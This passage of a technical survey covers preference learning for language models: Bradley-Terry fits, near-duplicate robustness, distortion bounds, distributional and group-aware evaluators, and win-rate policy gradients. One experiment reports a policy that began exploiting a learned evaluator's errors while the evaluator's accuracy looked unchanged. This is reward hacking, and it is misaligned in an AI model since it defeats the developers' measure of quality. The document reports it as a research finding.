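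Near-duplicates have a similar effect, because each copy of an output adds more comparisons with nearly the same output. Suppose the data contain four nearly identical versions of A, and readers split evenly between any two of these versions. Each version then has an average win rate of 0.54, and B has one of 0.52, since four of B's five pairings are now with a version of A. This can easily happen when a language model writes the outputs, because it may produce many versions of its most likely answer and few of any other.

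Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicates. Adding an output arbitrarily close to an existing one can change the scores by more than a fixed amount, even when the data give the true win rate for every pair. They proposed multiplying each pair's term in the loss by the weights of its two outputs, where an output's weight is the share of the space of possible outputs that lies closer to it than to any other output in the data.

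In one example, three outputs sit at three corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. Adding a near-duplicate of an output weighted 0.375 cuts the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the duplicate 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. The other two weights fall from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that this weighted fit is robust to duplicates if people give similar values to similar outputs. The developer has to define the space of possible outputs and choose a measure of similarity, such as the distance between numerical representations of the texts. The scores still rank outputs by an average win rate, now weighted, so the ranking may not follow the majority.

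Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The model also simulated three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard evaluator scored romance highest on the original descriptions and art highest after the researchers added near-duplicates, while the weighted evaluator's scores barely changed. The researchers chose this case to show the problem, so it does not indicate how often duplicates change a ranking in practice.

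### Choices without strengths

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on students' comparisons. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about other topics than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This helps most users slightly but harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

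Suppose that reading about the grant leaves 80% of students 0.1 points worse off and the other 20% a full point better off. The average student gains 0.12 points. If the 20% gain only 0.1 points, the average student loses 0.06. In both cases, 80% of students choose the answer without the grant, so the comparisons are identical even though the better answer is different. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no deterministic method can always rank outputs by average benefit from such choices, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. They also see some merit in ignoring how strong people's preferences are, because catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

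A developer could in principle estimate the strength of each person's preferences by asking them the same question many times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with a strong preference chooses the same output almost every time, while a person with a weak one chooses less consistently. But preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so the developer sees at most the share of people overall who prefer each output.

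Suppose 75% of two people's pooled comparisons favor the first of two summaries. Each person might score it 1.1 points higher, or one might be indifferent while the other scores it 10 points higher, for an average lead of 5. Changing the 10 to 100 would raise the average lead to 50 but hardly affect the pooled share. Procaccia and colleagues proved that, with two such people, any method's error in estimating the average scores can be arbitrarily large, even with unlimited data.

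The same limit applies to a single person whose preferences cover several prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider a developer choosing between two models. One answers a medical question better, and the other answers a question about style better. A developer who cares more about medicine and one who cares more about style would label both pairs of answers identically, but they want different models. Any method that uses only the labels must choose the same model for both developers, so it fails one of them. Their theorem concerns trade-offs between prompts, and it would hold even if everyone agreed.

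Whitfill and Slocum doubt that repeated choices would solve the problem, because people can be as sure about correcting an obvious spelling mistake as about correcting dangerous medical advice.

### How much average benefit the choices can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds the loss. In its model, each person values every output between 0 and 1, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$. The number $\beta$ is the same for everyone, and a larger $\beta$ means choices follow values more closely. If people choose their least valued output over their most valued one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6.

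They define a method's distortion as the highest average value that any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average value that the method's policy reaches. They take the worst possible population and let the number of comparisons grow without limit. A distortion of 2 means that people could get only half the benefit available. With one comparison per person and many outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

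$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.34 when $\beta$ is 4.6.

Their proof uses a population in which a minority cares a great deal about one output. Suppose 19% of people value output $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value $a$ at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With $\beta$ at 4.6, the minority chooses $a$ 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 39% of the time, so $a$ wins half its comparisons. All the other pairs also split evenly. Nothing in the data distinguishes $a$ from the other outputs, even though its average value is 0.19 and each of theirs is 0.08.

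Nash learning from human feedback, a method that looks for a policy no other policy beats on average, achieves this bound. With the three summaries, an unrestricted policy trained this way would always write A. Gölz and colleagues show that the Borda count does worse in the worst case. Its distortion can be as large as about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and never exceeds the square of the bound above, which is about 5.5 when $\beta$ is 4.6. Even a developer who cares about average benefit therefore has a reason to choose A, but only to guard against the worst population. If the brevity readers value B at one half, B is still the better choice.

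The difference grows when a limit on KL divergence keeps the policy close to a reference model. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three outputs. A large majority values $c$ highly, $a$ slightly and $b$ not at all, and a tiny minority values only $b$. Almost all the comparisons pair $a$ or $b$ with $c$. Because of the minority's votes, $b$ wins slightly more of these than $a$ does, so the evaluator scores $b$ above $a$, although $a$ has a far higher average value. The reference model almost never produces $c$, so the limit keeps the policy from producing it often, and the policy mostly produces $b$ instead.

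In cases like this, the distortion of ordinary RLHF grows exponentially with $\beta$, while Nash learning stays within the bound given earlier. If the developer samples the two outputs in each pair in a correlated way, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit. The exponential result depends on the compared outputs being very different from what the reference model usually writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of RLHF can be when the compared outputs match what the reference model usually writes.

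Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' comparisons of language models, also ranks models with a Bradley-Terry fit. It shows new and highly ranked models more often, and its ranking may be sensitive to which models it shows more often.

### What the remedies need

Developers can change the evaluator, collect more information or give different people different outputs. These remedies address different losses.

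| Remedy | What the developer needs | Main cost | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise evaluator without scores | The same comparisons | Up to one evaluation for every pair of outputs | How to choose a winner, and how much people care |
| Distribution over scores | The same comparisons | A few more numbers per output | Average benefit |
| Separate treatment of groups | Each person's group, in training and in use | Enough comparisons from every group | Disagreement within groups |
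| Strength labels | A statement of how much better one output is | More labelling time | Whether people use the scale in the same way |

A pairwise evaluator can report all three win rates in the example correctly. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits preferences into a linear part, which scores can represent, and a cyclic part, which they leave out. In the example, A's win rate against B is 10 percentage points above an even split, B's against C is 50 points above and A's against C is 10 points above. The closest set of scores puts B ahead of A by 7 points, B ahead of C by 33 and A ahead of C by 27. The remainder is a cycle in which A leads B, B leads C and C leads A by 17 points each. The majority preferences are not cyclic, but their cyclic part is large enough to reverse the order that the scores give A and B.

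The simplest pairwise evaluator is a language model that reads both outputs together. To compare 16 outputs it needs 120 evaluations, where a scalar evaluator needs 16, and its verdict can change with the order of the outputs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model. It reads each output once and turns it into a list of numbers. With two numbers per output, $v = (v_1, v_2)$, the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are

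$$s(y, y') = v_1 v_2' - v_2 v_1'.$$

Swapping the outputs reverses the sign, so their order cannot affect the result. If $v_2$ is the same constant for every output, the formula becomes a difference of scores and gives the Bradley-Terry model. Three outputs spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 instead form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. Using more numbers per output allows more complicated patterns.

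Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of cyclic preferences and report nearly perfect accuracy on it, while a Bradley-Terry evaluator did no better than guessing. They also report higher accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of learned evaluators. But knowing the win rates more accurately is not enough to decide which summary to write. If training averages the verdicts over opponents drawn evenly from A, B and C, B comes first again. If the goal of training is a policy that no other policy beats, the result is A. Such a policy exists even when preferences are cyclic.

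Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a distribution over scores. In one version, the evaluator gives output $a$ a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the predicted chance that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right).$$

A large standard deviation means that an output's value depends on something missing from the evaluator's input. The formula treats the two scores as independent, as if a different person had judged each output, so it leaves out who disagrees with whom.

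One test of this used a dataset from Anthropic in which labellers judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. A standard evaluator fitted to the whole dataset scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25% of jailbreak prompts (designed to get a harmful answer). An evaluator fitted only to the harmlessness labels did so on 4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance.

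With a distribution, the developer can rank outputs by a low estimate of their value, which penalises those that some people would score badly. If a harmful but useful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a safe answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest 1% of the distribution lies below −1.5 for the harmful answer and below 0.3 for the safe one, so the safe answer ranks higher. Ranking by this 1% point, the best distributional evaluator cut the failure rate on jailbreak prompts to 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard evaluator. Without this ranking rule, the two distributional evaluators had jailbreak failure rates of 30% and 32%, both worse than the standard evaluator's.

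This kind of caution is better suited to safety than to taste. In the three-summary example, it might favour B because 40% of readers dislike A, and it would do so even if the other 60% found B nearly useless.

If the developer knows which readers want brevity, the system can give A to them and B to the others, so everyone gets their first choice. Fitting a separate evaluator to each group is simple when the groups do not overlap. But ten overlapping groups, based for example on age, occupation and experience, can produce up to 1,024 combinations, most of which would have few comparisons.

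Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes group membership as an input. They guarantee the distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, using one comparison per person, in the limit of many comparisons. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is much higher when a group is small. For the same precision, a group with 5% of the population needs about twenty times as many comparisons in total as the whole population does. The bound stays the same if group membership is unrelated to preferences, and the distortion approaches 1 if almost all members of a group share a favourite that the policy is free to choose.

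Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison from each person in the training sample and used the remaining people's ratings to measure the benefit. In the worst-off of six overlapping groups, the average distortion was 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning on the pooled comparisons served the worst-off group worse than random choice did. The researchers chose the groups partly by judgement after looking at some of the data, which makes this a favourable test. The method also requires the system to know each user's groups and to be free to answer people differently, so a newspaper that prints one summary for all its readers cannot use it.

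Strength labels add the information that choices leave out. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers. The labellers said that each item took 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. The evaluator then learns scores whose differences match the stated amounts, by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i\big)^2,$$

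where $w_i$ is the amount for replacing $y_i$ with $y_i'$. With enough data, maximising these scores selects the model that the developer prefers, provided that the stated amounts are accurate and that a dollar is worth the same to the labeller in every case.

In one experiment, labellers judged responses to three prompts and then chose between two models that differed only on those prompts. Training on how much better labellers said one response was than the other favoured the model they chose in 90% of 401 cases. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on plain comparisons without a separate evaluator, did so in 83%. In a full training run on the labellers' data, the two methods favoured the preferred response in 52% and 51% of pairs. Weighting each pair by the stated amount widened the gap to 57% against 53%. DPO did better on differences of style, so the strength labels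 had shifted training towards the larger improvements.

Whitfill and Slocum treat the labels as evidence about one developer's preferences. Using them to compare people is harder. They suggest dividing each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, which puts the labellers on a common scale but hides whether one person cares more than another overall. Keeping the raw amounts would give more weight to people with more money to spend, who in the Pell Grant example are the students who do not need the grant.

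## Turning comparisons into a training objective

A pairwise evaluator compares two outputs at a time, but a policy-gradient step requires a number for each output. Ordinary RLHF gets that number by fitting scores to the comparisons, which can change the order of the outputs when evaluators disagree. An alternative is to skip the fitted scores and use each output's average result against other outputs as its advantage.

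### Differentiating through one output

Christiano's comparison function $C(a,a')$ lies between −1 and 1 and is antisymmetric, meaning that $C(a,a') = -C(a',a)$, so every output ties with itself. If $P$ is the probability that $a$ beats $a'$, then

$$P = \frac{1+C}{2}, \qquad C = 2P - 1.$$

A 70% chance of winning corresponds to $C = 0.4$. An evaluator that only picks a winner returns 1 or −1. The average of $C$ over many opponents is the share of wins minus the share of losses.

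*Optimizing with comparisons* samples $a$ and $a'$ independently from the current policy and passes the gradient only through $a$, treating $a'$ as if it did not depend on the policy.

Differentiating through both outputs would achieve nothing, because the average of $C$ over two draws from one policy is always zero. Swapping the names of the two draws leaves the average unchanged, while antisymmetry reverses its sign:

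$$\mathbb{E}\,C(a,a') = \mathbb{E}\,C(a',a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,C(a,a') = 0.$$

This is as true of a terrible policy as of an excellent one, since improving both sides leaves them even. The gradient of a constant is zero. For sampled outputs, differentiating through both gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(a,a')\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a')\big)\big] = 0,$$

which raises both outputs when $a$ wins and lowers both when $a'$ wins. The developer can still learn from both outputs by treating each in turn as the candidate. The plus sign then becomes a minus, so the step raises the winner and lowers the loser.

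Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training doesn't need a second model as the opponent. If one of two identical copies is trained to raise $C(a,a')$ and the other to lower it, both have the same task, because lowering $C(a,a')$ means raising $C(a',a)$ by antisymmetry. The copies therefore receive the same updates and stay identical, so the developer needs only one.

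### The win rate against a frozen copy

With a group of $K$ outputs, the advantage of output $i$ is its average result against the others:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} C(a_i, a_j).$$

Yu shows what this update does on average. Once $a_i$ is known, the other outputs are still independent draws from the policy, so each comparison has the same mean,

$$W_\pi(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\,C(a,a').$$

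The average update for one output is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[W_{\pi_\theta}(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big] = \nabla_{\phi}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\phi}\big[W_{\pi_\theta}(a)\big]\Big|_{\phi=\theta}.$$

On the right, $\theta$ is fixed and only $\phi$ varies. The step moves the policy in the direction that most increases its win rate against a frozen copy of itself. The developer then freezes the new policy and repeats the step.

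The advantages in a group sum to zero, so this method needs no separate baseline. For the same reason, the average advantage does not measure progress, since it stays at zero throughout training however much the policy improves. Measuring improvement requires comparing the policy against a fixed opponent, such as the model before training.

When $C$ is a difference of scores, $V(a) - V(a')$, this update maximises the average score, and the difference between two outputs' advantages always equals the difference between their scores. When the evaluator reports only wins and losses, the difference in advantages depends on what else the policy writes.

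### A worked example

Suppose an article has three possible summaries, and this time every reader ranks A above B and B above C. The policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the evaluator always picks the better of two summaries. A beats B and C, which together make up 80% of the policy's output, and ties with itself, so its average comparison score is 0.8.

| Summary | Probability | Average comparison | Change in logit |
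|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 | −0.21 |

The last column assumes that each summary has its own logit $z$, and that its probability is proportional to $e^{z}$. Raising the logit of $a$ changes $\log \pi(a)$ at a rate of $1 - \pi(a)$ and the log-probability of every other output at a rate of $-\pi(a)$. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the update to the logit is

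$$\pi(a)\Big(W_\pi(a) - \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi} W_\pi(b)\Big) = \pi(a)\,W_\pi(a),$$

because the average of $W_\pi$ is zero.

If the logits change by exactly the amounts in the table, the new probabilities are 23.4%, 52.4% and 24.2%. B has gained slightly because it beat C more often than it lost to A. A second step gives 27.8%, 52.2% and 20.0%. B now loses more often than it wins, so its logit starts to fall.

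Advantages computed from a single group are noisier than these averages. If a group of four contains B three times and C once, each B gets an advantage of ⅓ and C gets −1. Training on this group makes B more probable even though A is better. The policy can learn that A beats B only from groups that contain both.

An output that the policy rarely writes also receives few updates, however often it wins. Suppose A starts at 2%, B at 70% and C at 28%. A has an average comparison of 0.98, but its logit rises by only 0.02 while B's rises by 0.18, so A's probability falls from 2% to 1.9%. Yu searched 200,000 random combinations of rewards and policies and found that the best outputs lost probability in 3.2% of them. Training on scores can also make the best outputs less likely, because its updates contain the same factor $\pi(a)$.

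These setbacks do not make training settle stably on a worse output. A policy that always writes B gets no signal, since every comparison is a tie. But if it starts to write A occasionally, A wins nearly all its comparisons and its logit rises. Yu proved that when the outputs have a fixed true order, only policies that write the best outputs are stable under such small changes. The proof covers average updates to separate logits, whereas a language model's outputs share parameters.

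### Errors in the comparisons

An evaluator's mistakes affect the update by changing the average verdict on each pair. If the evaluator reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of its verdicts at random, the average verdict is multiplied by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. Reversing 25% of verdicts therefore halves the average. The random variation in each verdict doesn't shrink, so the developer needs roughly four times as many comparisons for an equally reliable step.

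Mistakes that happen mainly on close pairs do less damage. Suppose A and B are almost equally good, and the evaluator picks the wrong one 40% of the time but always recognises C as the worst.

| Errors | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| 25% of all verdicts | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| 40% of verdicts between A and B | 0.40 | 0.26 | −0.70 |

In the last row, C's average comparison is unchanged, so training removes C as fast as before. The order of the three is also unchanged, but A's lead over B has fallen from 0.70 to 0.14. The smaller lead matters little as long as A and B really are almost equal. But once C is gone, every informative comparison is close, and the errors slow all further progress.

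Position bias does not have to change the direction of the update. Showing the outputs in random order cancels a fixed bonus for the first output on average, leaving only extra noise. Always showing the candidate first gives every candidate the same bonus, which acts as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. The order must not depend on the outputs themselves, as it does when they are sorted by length.

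Yu defines position bias differently, as an evaluator that ignores the outputs and picks the first in a share $\beta$ of pairs. This bias preserves the direction of the average update but shortens it, because only a share $1-\beta$ of the verdicts still depend on the outputs. Yu's conclusion that the average update stays the same is therefore true only of its direction. A preference for long summaries, by contrast, changes $W_\pi$ itself, so more comparisons will not average it out.

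### Training experiments

Yu tested the method on six small control tasks, four of which appear in the table below. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated running and hopping robots, LunarLander is a landing craft, and Acrobot is a two-part pendulum that must swing upwards. These tasks take many steps, so Yu started eight runs from the same state and, at each time step, compared what happened in each run from then on. The average update is the same as before, except that each run is compared only with the runs still going at that step, and late steps that few runs reach count for less.

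A run may do well after a given point only because it was already in a good position. To correct for this, Yu added a critic, a network trained on earlier comparisons to predict the verdict from the two runs' positions alone. Subtracting this prediction from the actual verdict reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average.

A program generated the verdicts from each task's true rewards, and the comparison methods received only those verdicts. Yu wrote down the criteria for the main claims before running the experiments, and usually repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The table gives the average final reward with a 95% interval.

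| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | LunarLander | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons at each step | 1,481 ± 162 | 1,881 ± 414 | 262 ± 4 | −128 ± 94 |
| The same with a critic | 2,196 ± 523 | 2,114 ± 171 | 258 ± 12 | −86 ± 3 |
| Win rates of whole runs (Swamy and colleagues' method) | 1,310 ± 363 | 2,564 ± 688 | 102 ± 47 | −126 ± 94 |
| Rewards fitted to the same comparisons | 2,371 ± 690 | 1,827 ± 162 | 205 ± 11 | −208 ± 110 |
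| GRPO with the true rewards | 1,622 ± 208 | 1,914 ± 417 | 252 ± 13 | −129 ± 93 |

Step-by-step comparisons without the critic did not differ significantly from GRPO on any task, but this does not show that the two are equally good. Yu could establish equivalence within 10% only on LunarLander, because results on the other tasks varied too much between seeds.

Fitting rewards first was not clearly better or worse overall. It did worse on LunarLander, where the fitted rewards explained only about 70% of the comparisons. On HalfCheetah they explained 99%, and the method did about as well as comparisons with a critic.

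HalfCheetah was also the clearest failure. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that used the true rewards and its own critic, reached 4,488, three times the result of plain comparisons and twice that of comparisons with a critic. GRPO also did badly there, so the lack of reward sizes doesn't fully explain the failure. In a smaller test with five seeds, judging whole HalfCheetah runs produced almost no learning with either comparisons (−39) or rewards (2), while judging from each step onward produced scores of 1,094 and 1,123.

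Yu also took the advantages directly from a learned model instead of using the observed verdicts. On HalfCheetah this version learned fastest for about 1.2 million steps, then got steadily worse and finished at 798. The model's accuracy on pairs stayed at about 67% throughout, so tracking accuracy did not reveal that the policy had begun to exploit the model's errors.

In the tests of label noise, Yu made about 25% of the LunarLander verdicts wrong. Independent errors cut the final reward from 262 to 70, while errors near ties left it at 258 and position bias at 250. A smaller average verdict explains only part of this difference. If position bias affects clear and close pairs alike, it halves the average verdict at this error rate, as independent errors do, yet it did little harm. With the critic, the final reward was about 260 under every kind of noise. The critic was less reliable on Acrobot,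 where one of ten runs with it failed under position bias and two failed when the judge picked the first option whenever it was unsure.

The test with a real judge used the landing task described earlier, which also required landing on the left. Across the five policies trained on Flash-Lite's comparisons, 99% of the runs that did not crash ended on the left, compared with 52% for PPO trained on the ordinary reward. Only 27% of runs landed, while 30% crashed and 43% ran out of time. This landing rate missed the target Yu had set for extending the experiment, so the experiment stopped at five seeds. During training, the judge's verdicts matched the true objective on only 60% to 69% of pairs.

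The paper is still a draft by a single author. It covers small networks in simulators that can restart several runs from the same state. Except in the landing test, every comparison is based on rewards that a program could already compute.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, tried the same kind of update on a language model that summarises text. Their step multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ by

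$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The first two terms equal $C/2$, and the last is the KL penalty. When $y'$ comes from the current policy, this is Christiano's recipe with a penalty added. PaLM 2 Large, a Google model acting as judge, preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 98.3% of the time, and to an ordinary RLHF model's 48.9% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the second comparison is not a fair test of the two methods, because they used a different learned evaluator for each and did not tune the settings closely.

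### Is win rate the right measure?

The recipe maximises a win rate, but a developer could judge a model in other ways, such as by its average score. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation that follows from preference data alone. They start from two conditions:

- If there is one prompt, one output and one opposing output, the evaluation must rise with the probability that the output wins.
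- If a model mixes two ways of writing, its evaluation must be the average of theirs, weighted by how often it uses each. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

The first condition fixes the value of every single case as $h(P)$, for some increasing function $h$. The second builds every other case out of those by averaging. The evaluation must therefore be

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi,\;y' \sim \mu}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big],$$

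which is the ordinary win rate when $h(P) = P$.

These conditions rule out several common measures. One is the share of stored pairs that a model ranks correctly, which counts outputs that the model may never write. Another is the DPO loss, which can improve while the win rate falls, because a training step can separate the stored pairs better while moving probability to bad outputs that are not in the data. Training on fresh outputs changes this for at least one method related to DPO, identity preference optimisation. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the online version of this method is equivalent to a simple policy gradient in which the model plays against itself.

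Another common method trains the model to imitate the winning outputs. Zhang and Ranganath calculate how far this can go. If both outputs in each pair come from the original model and training fits the winners perfectly, the new model's win rate against the original is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q),$$

averaged over prompts, where $q$ is an output's win rate against the original model and the variance is over that model's outputs. In the three-summary example, the win rates are 0.90, 0.55 and 0.15, with a variance of 0.07. Imitation therefore gives a win rate of 64%, with A at 36%, B at 55% and C at 9%. Always writing A would give 90%.

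The developer must still choose $h$ and the opponent. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and $h$ is the log-odds, the formula gives the policy's average score minus the opponent's, so ordinary RLHF also passes the test. In the earlier example of plain and bold summaries, the log-odds favours the bold style, while an $h$ that rises steeply around 50% comes close to counting wins regardless of their margin and favours the plain style.

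Zhang and Ranganath proved that under the Bradley-Terry model, every choice of $h$ and opponent leads to the same best policy if the policy can produce the highest-scoring output for every prompt. That condition fails for the plain and bold styles, because the policy cannot distinguish the articles that suit the bold style from those that don't. A KL penalty can also make the best policy depend on $h$.

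A developer may also reject the averaging condition, perhaps because variety among the outputs matters, or because one very bad result matters more than many good ones. The condition also weights prompts by frequency rather than importance. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples during DPO training and found that performance on some of them got steadily worse, which suggests that training was making trade-offs nobody had chosen between prompts. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) argues from lower bounds that preferences alone are not enough for progress on qualitative reasoning tasks, though even modest information about the strength of those preferences could help greatly.

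A good objective does not guarantee good training. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model, on two preference datasets, using three choices of $h$, four strengths of KL penalty and three evaluators. One evaluator was the model that also supplied the labels and judged the final results, so it made no errors by the standard of the test. Win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70% on one dataset and from 44% to 67% on the other. In 19 of the 72 settings, the trained model lost more often than it won.

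No choice of $h$ was consistently best, and the error-free evaluator did not reliably help. A training run's success at optimising its own objective predicted its final win rate better than any of these choices did. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that the methods with the best objectives are the hardest to optimise. In their analysis, RLHF is better in theory than DPO and imitation but harder to train than either. They suggest repeating win-rate training with several random seeds, and choosing among saved versions of a DPO model by measured win rate instead of loss.

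## Score-scale problems that comparison removes and information it discards

A learned evaluator can rank outputs correctly and still give them scores that mislead training. Its scores may be higher on some prompts than on others, or nearly all fall within a narrow band. It may exaggerate the differences between the outputs it scores highest, or occasionally give a poor output an enormous score. Training on win rates removes some of these faults because win rates don't depend on the size of the scores. GRPO already corrects others by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation.

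The table compares three ways of turning the scores of a group of $G$ outputs into advantages. A hard win rate counts the comparisons each output wins and ignores the margins.

| Fault in the scores | Subtracting the group mean | GRPO | Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset between prompts | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it |
| Narrow band | Leaves it | Stretches every group to the same spread | Stretches every group to the same spread |
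| Scale stretched at the top | Leaves it | Limits the top advantage but distorts the others | Removes it |
| Rare, huge mistaken score | Leaves it | Caps the advantage at $\sqrt{G-1}$ | Caps the win rate at 1 |

### Changes of scale that leave the advantages alone

Suppose the developer replaces every score $r$ with $f(r)$, where $f$ is strictly increasing. This is a monotone transformation, such as squaring scores that are all positive. The hard win rate of output $i$ in its group is

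$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[r_i > r_j],$$

with half a point for a tie. Because $f$ is strictly increasing, $f(r_i) > f(r_j)$ exactly when $r_i > r_j$, and equal scores stay equal. Every term in the sum is therefore the same as before, and so is the win rate. The function can even differ from prompt to prompt, as long as the developer compares only outputs for the same prompt.

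GRPO's advantages survive a narrower set of changes. If $f(r) = ar + c$ with $a > 0$, the group's mean becomes $a\bar r + c$ and its standard deviation becomes $as$, so

$$\frac{(a r_i + c) - (a\bar r + c)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

Shifting the scores and multiplying them by a positive constant are the only changes that always preserve GRPO's advantages in groups of three or more. For any three scores $u < v < w$, the advantages determine the ratio $(v-u)/(w-u)$, because subtracting cancels the mean and dividing cancels the standard deviation. A function $f$ that preserves the advantages must therefore preserve this ratio, which puts the point $(v, f(v))$ on the straight line between $(u, f(u))$ and $(w, f(w))$. Since this holds for every three scores, the graph of $f$ is a straight line. In a group of two, the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so GRPO uses only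 the order of the scores, as a comparison does.

Yu also proves the result for win rates, but notes that in tasks with many steps, the transformation must apply to the total that the evaluator compares, because transforming the reward at each step can change the order of the totals. For example, rewards of 0 and 3 add up to less than rewards of 2 and 2, but their squares add up to more.

### Offsets between prompts

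The Bradley-Terry fit leaves an arbitrary constant in each article's scores. This constant might put every football summary above every election summary, but it cancels out in all three methods in the table.

Subtracting one average for all articles would not work, because the football summaries would all stay above it and even poor ones would get positive advantages. A developer who already subtracts a group mean doesn't need win rates to solve this problem.

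Evaluators may also use more of their scale on some prompts than on others. If the score gaps between football summaries are half as large as equally important gaps between election summaries, subtracting the mean gives football half the weight it should have. GRPO and win rates correct this, but they also give similar weight to articles whose summaries differ in more and less important ways. An article with one libellous summary and three good ones gets about the same total weight as an article whose summaries differ only in punctuation.

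### Scores in a narrow band

Language models used as judges often give scores in a narrow range. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *ArenaRL*, which trains models to plan trips and write research reports. The judge's scores bunch between about 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1 as the policy improves and its outputs become more alike.

When scores fall in a narrow range, the evaluator may be using a small part of its scale for large differences in quality, or the outputs may be almost equally good. The scores alone are not enough to tell which is true. Training should stretch the scores in the first case, but stretching them in the second turns trivial differences into strong advantages.

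GRPO gives the same advantages to a group of summaries with scores of 0.810, 0.812, 0.815 and 0.823 as to a group with scores of 0.25, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.90. The deviations from the mean are exactly fifty times as large in the second group, but so is the standard deviation.

| Method | Scores from 0.810 to 0.823 | Scores from 0.25 to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted | −0.005, −0.003, 0, 0.008 | −0.25, −0.15, 0, 0.40 |
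| GRPO | −1.01, −0.61, 0, 1.62 | −1.01, −0.61, 0, 1.62 |
| Hard win rate | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 |
| Win rate with gaps below 0.05 as ties | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 |
| Graded win rate | 0.498, 0.499, 0.500, 0.503 | 0.419, 0.451, 0.500, 0.630 |

Hard win rates are also the same for both groups, so switching from scores to ranks doesn't stop trivial differences from counting as much as large ones. Multiplying the first group's scores by 50 and subtracting 40.25 gives the second group's scores without changing their order, so no method that uses only the order can tell the groups apart.

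Ties and graded probabilities do distinguish the two groups. An output's graded win rate is the average of its Bradley-Terry probabilities $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$ over the other outputs in the group. The best summary's graded win rate is 0.003 above one half in the first group and 0.130 above in the second. Training on these numbers gives the first group about a fiftieth of the second group's influence.

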